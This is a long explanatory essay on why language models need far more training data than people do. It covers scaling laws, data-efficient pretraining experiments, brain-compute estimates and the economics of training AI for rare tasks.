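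In his argument from marginal cost, Patel avoids the dispute about childhood by starting with a model that has already been pretrained. He says an educated person can learn one more programming language without the hundreds of experts that AI companies hire for each skill. These experts write sample answers, explain their reasoning and write grading rules. He points to job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

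The model also practises each task far more often. Patel says a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts. One common training method has the model write a group of answers to the same problem, grades them, and adjusts the parameters according to:

Push towards an answer = (its score − group's average score) / spread of the group's scores

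If all the model's answers to a problem fail, their scores are equal and it learns nothing from that problem. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, a group of 8 answers has only an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 500 has a 99% chance. Each grade also carries little information, about 0.08 bits on average when success is that rare. A student who gets the problem wrong can read the worked solution and see which step failed. The model therefore needs some of its extra practice because it learns from grades alone.

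Some of Patel's examples match human learning better than others. An office worker can learn to tidy a Word file in an afternoon, so needing hundreds of experts to teach it looks absurd. But his list also includes lawyers writing up the checks a company makes before buying another, which people learn after law school and years of supervised work with many teachers. A new programming language is also quick to learn mainly for someone who already knows one.

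Patel's own economic argument supports the reply that companies are paying for reliability and breadth. A company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions, so $30 million spent on a skill adds only three cents to each of a billion sessions. At that cost, a company has little reason to find out whether ten experts would have been enough. Sutskever suggests that researchers also design training tasks to resemble the tests on which they want a new model to score well. Under either explanation, we can't infer from the spending how many examples a model needs.

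### How few examples are enough?

Experiments with small training sets are better evidence. Je and Raffel's results already showed that the number needed varies widely from task to task.

In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, with worked solutions written by a Google model. Its score on a 30-problem competition for strong American school students rose from 27% to 50%. Training it instead on all 59,000 problems they had collected raised the score only to 53%. The 1,000 problems are a realistic amount of practice for a person, since a keen student could work through them in a year at three a day.

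In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small model on a single mathematics problem, which it attempted repeatedly. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 other problems rose from 36% to 73.6%. Learning to present answers in the expected form accounted for all but 8.6 percentage points of that gain. The remainder is still notable, but one problem can't teach much mathematics, so the model must mostly have learned to use what it already knew.

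That limits what these experiments show about Patel's claim. They show that a pretrained model can improve a great deal with few new examples when its pretraining covered the subject, just as an experienced programmer picks up another language quickly. They don't show that it could do so in a job whose methods are mostly unwritten. Models can translate an unfamiliar language from a book in the prompt about as well as a person, which suggests that new material alone isn't the obstacle. A fairer test of Patel's argument would give a model and an experienced programmer the same manual, exercises and feedback for a newly invented programming language, and count how many exercises each needed before their programs worked reliably.

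## Could a bigger network or more computation make up the difference?

People have far less data for each adjustable connection than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a leading model has roughly 5 trillion parameters, though some estimates for the brain go as high as 150 trillion. He calculates that an 18-year-old has encountered 200 million words, which works out to at least half a million synapses per word. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has 2 to 20 tokens per parameter.

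In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger language models need less text than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that people may need few words because their brains are so large, in which case a network of the same size would need few words too.

### A formula for loss

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a scaling law to the results, which researchers usually call the Chinchilla law after the model DeepMind then built:

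L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. The model's loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text.

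N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / N^α is the extra error from limited parameters, and B / D^β is the extra error from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow.

Because the two errors simply add up, a larger network can reduce only the error from limited size. To find out how much data that could save, we start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for the computation spent on training it. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D, so engineers with a fixed budget have to trade size against data. At the best balance, a model 1% larger with 1% less data would have the same loss, which means that:

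α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The error from limited size is therefore β/α times the error from limited data. An infinitely large network would have no error from limited size, so it could reach the same loss even if its error from limited data were 1 + β/α times as large. It would need less data by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that DeepMind's published constants fitted its own data poorly, and estimated new ones. The table gives the saving with both sets of constants. The column for a network 20 times larger corresponds to Patel's figures for the brain and a leading model.

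| Constants | α | β | Data saved by a network 20 times larger | Data saved by an infinitely large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.5-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Corrected (2024) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 4-fold | 7-fold |

A child hears at most 100 million words by age 13. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 14,000 times that number. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the same loss, still about 1,900 times the child's total.

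Patel did essentially this calculation, got a factor of about ten, and concluded that people must be on a different scaling curve. The arithmetic supports his conclusion, at least for compute-optimal models. But a different prior can produce a different curve. The formula's constants describe networks that start with random parameters. Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining cut the amount of Python data needed a thousandfold, a far larger reduction than the formula allows even for an infinitely large network.

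### Models that are small for their data

The factor of seven or eight is too low for many models now in use, because companies train them on more text than is optimal for their size. Companies do this because a smaller model costs less to run, even though it costs more to train to a given standard. Patel and Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount.

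A model like this has reduced its error from limited data so far that its small size causes most of the remaining error. An infinitely large network could therefore match it with much less text. If a model trains on k times the optimal amount for its size, the saving becomes:

(1 + (β/α) × k^β)^(1/β)

With k at 100, the saving is 140-fold with the original constants and 180-fold with the corrected ones. This is a substantial correction to Patel's argument, but even a 180-fold saving would only reduce the gap between an adult and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens from 50,000-fold to nearly 300-fold.

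The correction may not apply in full. Patel himself estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters and are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, that is 20 tokens per parameter, about the Chinchilla amount, and 500 trillion would be only five times that. These estimates are compatible with the hundredfold figure if it is based only on the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many current designs are a small fraction of the total.

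Using the formula for a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses is also a long extrapolation. Such a network would be 6,000 times larger than the largest models the formula was fitted to, which had about 16 billion parameters. Those models were all transformers, and none went through its training text more than once. The calculation also compares networks at equal loss, but people predict the next word less accurately than leading models do, so a network that only had to predict as well as a person would need less text.

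Loss also doesn't measure skill directly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The scaling law doesn't cover that gain or the practice it required.

### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computation

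An infinitely large network would in practice do badly with ordinary training, because a large network can memorise a small text without learning much that applies to other text. Engineers call this overfitting, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to avoid overfitting when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate for a person's language up to adulthood.

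With standard methods, repeating the text helped at first but then worsened predictions on new text. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The researchers fixed this mainly with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero, so the network has more trouble memorising accidents of the text. For the largest models, the best setting was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew:

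Loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so loss falls much faster with size once training makes good use of the data. But the gains soon shrink. Beyond 1.4 billion parameters, a larger network can lower the loss by only about 0.04.

Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. The networks started from different random numbers and saw the text in different orders, so each probably learned somewhat different features of it. An ensemble of three networks, each with 300 million parameters, beat the best result the formula predicts for a single network of any size. The table shows the lowest loss each approach could reach and the number of equally likely tokens it corresponds to.

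| What grows without limit | Lowest loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one network | 3.43 | 31 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter networks | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same, with more passes and less weight decay for each network | 3.27 | 26 |

Combining unlimited size with an unlimited number of networks gave the best result. The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens, to match it. A single small network trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of their improvement, so most of the benefit of an ensemble doesn't require running many networks after training.

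The fivefold saving already includes the gain from infinite size, so we can't multiply it by the factor of seven or eight from the Chinchilla formula. It was also measured against a method that could repeat the text. In a separate test on mathematical web pages, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat an ordinary training run through all 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold saving. The networks in that test had already been pretrained on other text.

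### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest way to train a network on less text is to repeat the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites 2023 experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on the same total amount of new text. Further repetition helped less and less.

In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues tried rewriting text instead of repeating it. They searched a collection for pairs of related documents, trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and added the new documents it wrote to the training text. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters learned more from this mixture than from repeating the originals. On question-answering tests, they achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would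 have brought. The model that wrote the new documents had learned only from the same collection, so unlike the GPT-4 stories in BabyLM, they didn't pass on what a larger model had learned from other text. However, the search for related pairs did use an outside model.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a warm-up that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated at every step by a rule that depends on its neighbours. The researchers generated sequences of grids, each with a different random rule, and discarded those that were too simple or too chaotic. To predict the next grid, a network had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

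After warming up on about 160 million tokens from the automata, the network trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. It reached a given loss 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network without the warm-up, so it needed roughly a third less data. Warming up on ten times as much web text helped less. Resetting the attention layers after the warm-up removed most of the benefit, so the network had probably learned ways of finding patterns in its input. Like McCoy and Griffiths's invented languages, the automata gave it a prior.

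These methods might achieve more together than any one does alone, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* treats warm-up training and heavy regularisation as competing uses of spare computation, so their savings may overlap. Companies have also had little reason to perfect them while new text was plentiful. That is changing, since Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining computation grows fourfold.

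### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

If leading companies' models were now learning much more from each token, we might expect to see it in their loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and had fallen to 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those figures correspond to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

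Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is very recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

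Under the scaling law, we would expect the opposite. If companies multiply network size and data by the same factors every year, the two errors shrink by the same percentages every year, so loss falls by less each time. For loss to fall faster, either size and data must have grown much more quickly than before, or the law's constants must have improved.

OpenAI's chart doesn't show which, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training computation. We would need a plot of loss against the number of training tokens to judge sample efficiency. Even that would be hard to interpret if OpenAI had changed the kind of text it used, since a model trained on more code will predict code better.

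gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the timing. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then released a model in about March 2026 that its president described as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied all the accumulated improvements, and then used its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

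Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is consistent with this. Techkoll reports that METR found a less clear acceleration in that record, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies tested their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

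Some of the fall could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token if nobody corrects for it. That 2024 change wouldn't explain a break in 2026, though. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

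Networks can improve through better data as well as through more data and better learning. Patel and Han tested this on a small scale by training networks with every combination of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

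As in the puzzle of the 2²⁰ rules, more informative examples speed up learning without making the learner better. If OpenAI's recent models benefited this way, part of the fall in loss would come from choosing text more carefully. Patel and Han warn that selection may matter less for large models, which have room to store even mediocre material. Their collections are also older than OpenAI's 2026 models.

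Techkoll reports that the acceleration also hasn't appeared in two broad indices of model capability. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss. So the record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but weak evidence that its models now need fewer examples to learn a skill.

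### How much the brain computes for each word

A brain may use more computation on each word than a network does. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated from how neurons work that matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At a middle value of 10¹⁵, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ operations in 18 years, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for each of 200 million words.

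Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model that used all of its 5 trillion parameters would need 3 × 10¹³ operations per token, a hundredth of what the person's brain uses per word. But over 10 trillion tokens, it would use about 500 times as much computation as the person does in total. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain uses about as much computation per word as the model does per token, and at the high end it uses 10,000 times as much. The estimate also includes everything the brain does besides language.

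Some of the brain's computation happens long after the experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later recordings showed neurons replaying whole routes in the right order, up to about twenty times faster than the rat had run them. EfficientZero V2 similarly goes back over recordings of its games.

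Replay seems to help with learning. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats in a maze each day and, while the rats rested afterward, used electrical pulses to interrupt the brief bursts of brain activity in which most replay occurs. These rats learned more slowly than others that received the same pulses shortly after the bursts. Sleep helps infants too. Manuela Friedrich and colleagues taught infants aged 9 to 16 months invented names for kinds of objects. They reported in 2015 that infants who then napped extended the names to new objects of the same kind, while those who stayed awake did not.

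But replay probably doesn't amount to thousands of extra passes. Suppose a sleeping rat has one burst every two seconds, each lasting a tenth of a second and running at twenty times normal speed. If every burst contained useful replay, an hour of sleep would cover about an hour of experience, so the rat would go over its day once more at most. Replay could still be more valuable than repeating a text from beginning to end if the brain selects what is worth repeating, such as the route that led to food.

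Single neurons are also more complicated than the units in an artificial network, which add up their inputs and apply a simple function. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

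If each neuron is equivalent to a small network, the brain effectively has more than 100 trillion parameters. Under the scaling law, this would make little difference to how much data it needs, because the calculation for an infinitely large network already allows for any number of parameters. Complex neurons could account for more of the gap only if their structure makes useful patterns easier to learn, as the design of a convolutional network does for images. In 2025 Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi found that image networks with branches modelled on those of real neurons performed as well as ordinary networks while using far fewer parameters. The branched networks were also less prone to overfitting, which is a reason to test whether they need fewer examples.

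## Would a remaining gap mean that deep learning lacks a basic ability?

With current methods, making networks larger or using more computation reduces the text they need by far too little to match a child. If people still needed fewer examples than networks after we counted the earlier experience of both, the gap could have four causes, with different implications for deep learning.

| Possible cause | Missing ability or missing ingredient? | Evidence that would point to it |
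|---|---|---|
| A poorer prior | An ingredient, because pretraining and meta-learning already supply priors | The gap shrinks when the network gets suitable pretraining, or when people lose their usual cues |
| A poorer learning rule | Perhaps an ability, if no known rule learns as much from each example | The gap remains when prior, data, goals and computation are equal |
| Poorer goals | Partly an ingredient, because curiosity is easy to program but most human drives are not | The gap shrinks when the network gets examples that a person chose |
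| Less computation per example | An ingredient that companies can buy | The network keeps catching up as computation grows and data stays fixed |

Any learning method can suffer from a weak prior, not only neural networks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses a theoretical method of learning any computable pattern and concludes that every method a real computer can run needs restrictive inductive biases, so deep networks need them too.

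A harder version of the puzzle with 2²⁰ rules could help tell a poor prior from a poor learning rule. Suppose a person needs 3 examples to solve the original puzzle and a network needs 20. We then give both a puzzle with 2⁴⁰ rules, on which the person's prior again saves 17 examples, so the person needs 23. If the network lacks only the prior, it needs 40, which is still 17 more than the person. If it has the same prior but learns less from each example, it needs about 153, because the ratio stays at 20 to 3. The comparison is less clear on real tasks, because a prior seldom helps equally on an easy task and a hard one.

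Nobody knows the brain's learning rule. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says it is almost certainly not backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each parameter contributed to an error. But the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy neurons, and on computers they don't perform as well as the usual methods. The essay therefore argues that a better rule probably doesn't explain much of the gap. This weaker performance is a good reason not to expect much from the known alternatives, but they are only guesses about how the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are still toy models.

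Head-camera video is a partial test of whether goals explain the gap, because the child has already chosen where to look. The network trained on S's recordings still had trouble recognising objects outside S's home, so well-chosen data didn't close the gap by itself. But the network had only 61 hours of video and couldn't choose what to look at next.

### Eighteen years, then thirty hours

Byrnes argues that a method is missing, using the driving challenge described earlier, in which a general algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then 30 hours in real cars. He predicts that every known algorithm would fail. The 18 years of experience mean that such a failure couldn't be explained by the usual defence of networks, which is that they lack the childhood experience a teenager brings to her first driving lesson.

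However, the challenge gives the network no equivalent of evolution. The teenager would still have an innate prior, innate goals and perhaps far more computation for each hour of experience. A failure could therefore have any of the four causes, and would be evidence of a missing learning rule only if giving the network the other three didn't help. Nobody has run the experiment, so the failure is also a prediction.

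Byrnes rejects the reply that such a system already exists in principle but would be too large for a car or too expensive to train. One reason is his estimate, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of non-redundant learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory in Tesla's current hardware.

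But a learner may need to be much larger than a network that can store what it learned. In the experiments with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues had to train eight networks before a single small one could be trained to imitate them and keep most of the benefit. A brain might likewise need all its synapses to learn quickly, even if a network small enough to run in a car could store what it learned.

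The reply about size is less convincing for robots, because an arm bolted to a bench can be controlled by a much larger computer than a car can carry. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. But the person already has years of practice with her own hands, so a fair comparison here also requires a network with comparable earlier training.

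The essay's author expects the missing algorithmic ideas to require more computation, but admits that he may lack the imagination to see alternatives. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Until somebody builds such a system, the need for more computation may still explain why nobody has met the challenge.

### Do ordinary factors add up?

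The essay argues the opposite, that several ordinary factors together can explain most of the gap. People have better priors, more senses, larger brains and innate rewards, and they probably practise inside a world model. How much each factor matters depends on the comparison. For example, the small size of a car's onboard computer matters for driving, while the lack of sight and touch matters more for language.

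Engineers can get most of these advantages by using more computation, but they have had little reason to do so while data was cheap. In programming, running the code usually takes less computation than having a network predict what the code would do, and the result is more accurate. Companies therefore train language models on real attempts and have so far made little use of learned world models in that training.

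Byrnes concedes that one version of this story is coherent, in which the brain is like an enormous language model and learns from less data because of its size. Byrnes rejects it partly because brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a learned model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. But these differences mean that deep learning lacks a basic ability only if engineers can't add what the brain has. The essay's author also lists world models and continual learning among the missing pieces, and thinks the main remaining work is to combine and scale them.

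Deep learning may also lack the ability to plan at several levels. To make a sandwich, a person plans to get bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over a cat. One reader of the essay thinks that large pretrained networks already do some of this, but that few systems use such plans to learn from a world model.

Several modest improvements could close a very large gap if their effects multiplied. Five separate tenfold reductions in the data a model needs would combine to a 100,000-fold reduction, twice the 50,000-fold gap between an adult's 200 million words and a model's 10 trillion tokens. But two methods may correct the same inefficiency, in which case using both would help little more than using one.

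Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found examples of both. They again used only 200 million tokens of web text and had an outside model write 32 additions to each document. The table shows how much more real text ordinary training would have needed to do equally well.

| What the researchers added | Saving in real text |
|---|---|
| Rewritten versions, shuffled together | 1.48-fold |
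| Rewritten versions, joined to the original as one long document | 1.64-fold |
| Short explanations inserted between parts of the original | 1.80-fold |

All three methods still helped when the researchers combined them with ensembling. Self-distillation, in which a network learns from the output of another network of the same design, didn't help in combination, although it had helped by itself in the group's earlier work. If the 1.80-fold saving and the earlier fivefold saving multiplied, the total would be about ninefold. Some of that saving might come from the outside model, which had trained on far more text, though the researchers expect a similar benefit without one.

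qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving with ten networks of 1.8 billion parameters each. Trained on 100 million tokens, they matched an ordinary model trained on a billion.

Combining ordinary factors has achieved more in video games. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), combined a larger network with several other design changes. Their agent passed the human benchmark on Atari 100k, which allows two hours of play per game. The other changes let the larger network help despite so little play. Testing each factor separately can therefore underestimate their combined effect as well as overestimate it.

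For language, the methods that researchers have shown to work together reduce the data needed about tenfold, while the raw gap is at least 50,000-fold. Some of the extra data gives networks knowledge that no adult has. Some of the gap might disappear if a network had a child's senses and innate rewards and was as large as a brain, but nobody has combined all of these in one system. It is therefore plausible that ordinary factors are enough to explain the gap, but this is as untested as Byrnes's prediction about driving.

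### The same premise and different forecasts

People who think current methods lack something basic can still disagree about how close general AI is, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away. He takes the brain as proof that a fairly simple and much more efficient method exists, since one design that fits in a small genome produced farming, science and computers. He thinks that once researchers get such a method to do something impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further work. He therefore sees a large gap as a warning that AI could improve very suddenly and with little further work.

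Yarrow Bouchard reaches a more reassuring conclusion in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), putting the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000 because general intelligence requires fast learning and nobody knows how to provide it. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard says we can't even guess whether the wait will be 30 years or 120.

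Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then practised against itself for what Bouchard estimates was 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so Bouchard calculates that people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates AlphaStar's practice against itself at 13,300 years, which would reduce the ratio to under 600. AlphaStar had learned nothing before it started on StarCraft, so neither ratio shows how much practice a pretrained model would need.

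Bouchard argued that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field because they generalise poorly. OpenAI's models have since weakened this argument by producing important new results in mathematics. Evidently, a system that learns inefficiently can still make discoveries.

The larger the gap, the more valuable a better method would be, but we can't predict from the gap's size how hard that method is to find or when someone will find it.

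### When does the gap matter in practice?

A company can tolerate very inefficient training if it uses the result often enough:

Cost per use = (cost of data and training / number of uses) + running cost

In the earlier example, $30 million of training added three cents to the cost of each of a billion sessions. The essay concludes that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it always needed a hundred times as much data as people do. Patel accepts the argument for common tasks, but thinks many jobs regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

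AI might also close the gap itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that automated researchers will find a learning method at least as efficient as the human one. They could develop it on digital tasks and then use it elsewhere, because learning methods transfer better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's training method can train a network to master either chess or Go, but a network trained only on chess can't play Go.

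However, a method can work in a new field without being efficient there. AlphaZero needs to play millions of games to learn each new one, and EfficientZero V2 learned some Atari games quickly but made almost no progress in Private Eye. To address this, Forethought proposes testing each new method on many different tasks and keeping the methods that transfer.

Poor sample efficiency could also slow the research meant to improve it. Today's models understand transformers because they have read countless tutorials, discussions and programs, not just the original paper. A method that AI has just invented would have no such literature. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". It expects AI to compensate by generating its own practice material, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time the research takes.

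Until someone finds a better method, spreading the cost works badly for rare tasks. If a skill cost $30 million and people needed it only 1,000 times, each use would have to cover $30,000. A learner that needed a hundredth as much data might cut that to $300. Bouchard's example is a factory worker who uses an obscure tool that appears in hardly any videos. For most jobs, Forethought suggests that 1,000 people could record themselves at work and produce about 300 years of experience in four months. That wouldn't work for a job that only one person does, so the AI would have to learn by watching that person, as an apprentice does.

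Another problem is that some tasks are private. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, because patients expect confidentiality, and many business negotiations are held in private. A pretrained model may need fewer examples of therapy and negotiation than Bouchard assumes, since its training data includes a lot of writing about both. Companies also guard their internal data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought proposes that an AI company train a separate model for each of these companies, which no other company could use. But each company would then have to pay for its own model, so the number of examples needed would matter again.

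Some tasks change too soon for the training to have been worthwhile. AlphaStar stopped rising at a certain point in the top league. Its parameters were fixed, and some leading players suspect that their colleagues played it often enough to learn its weaknesses. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a learner has to keep updating what it knows. A current model can adapt through its prompt if someone writes down what has changed, but an opponent with a new strategy doesn't explain it.
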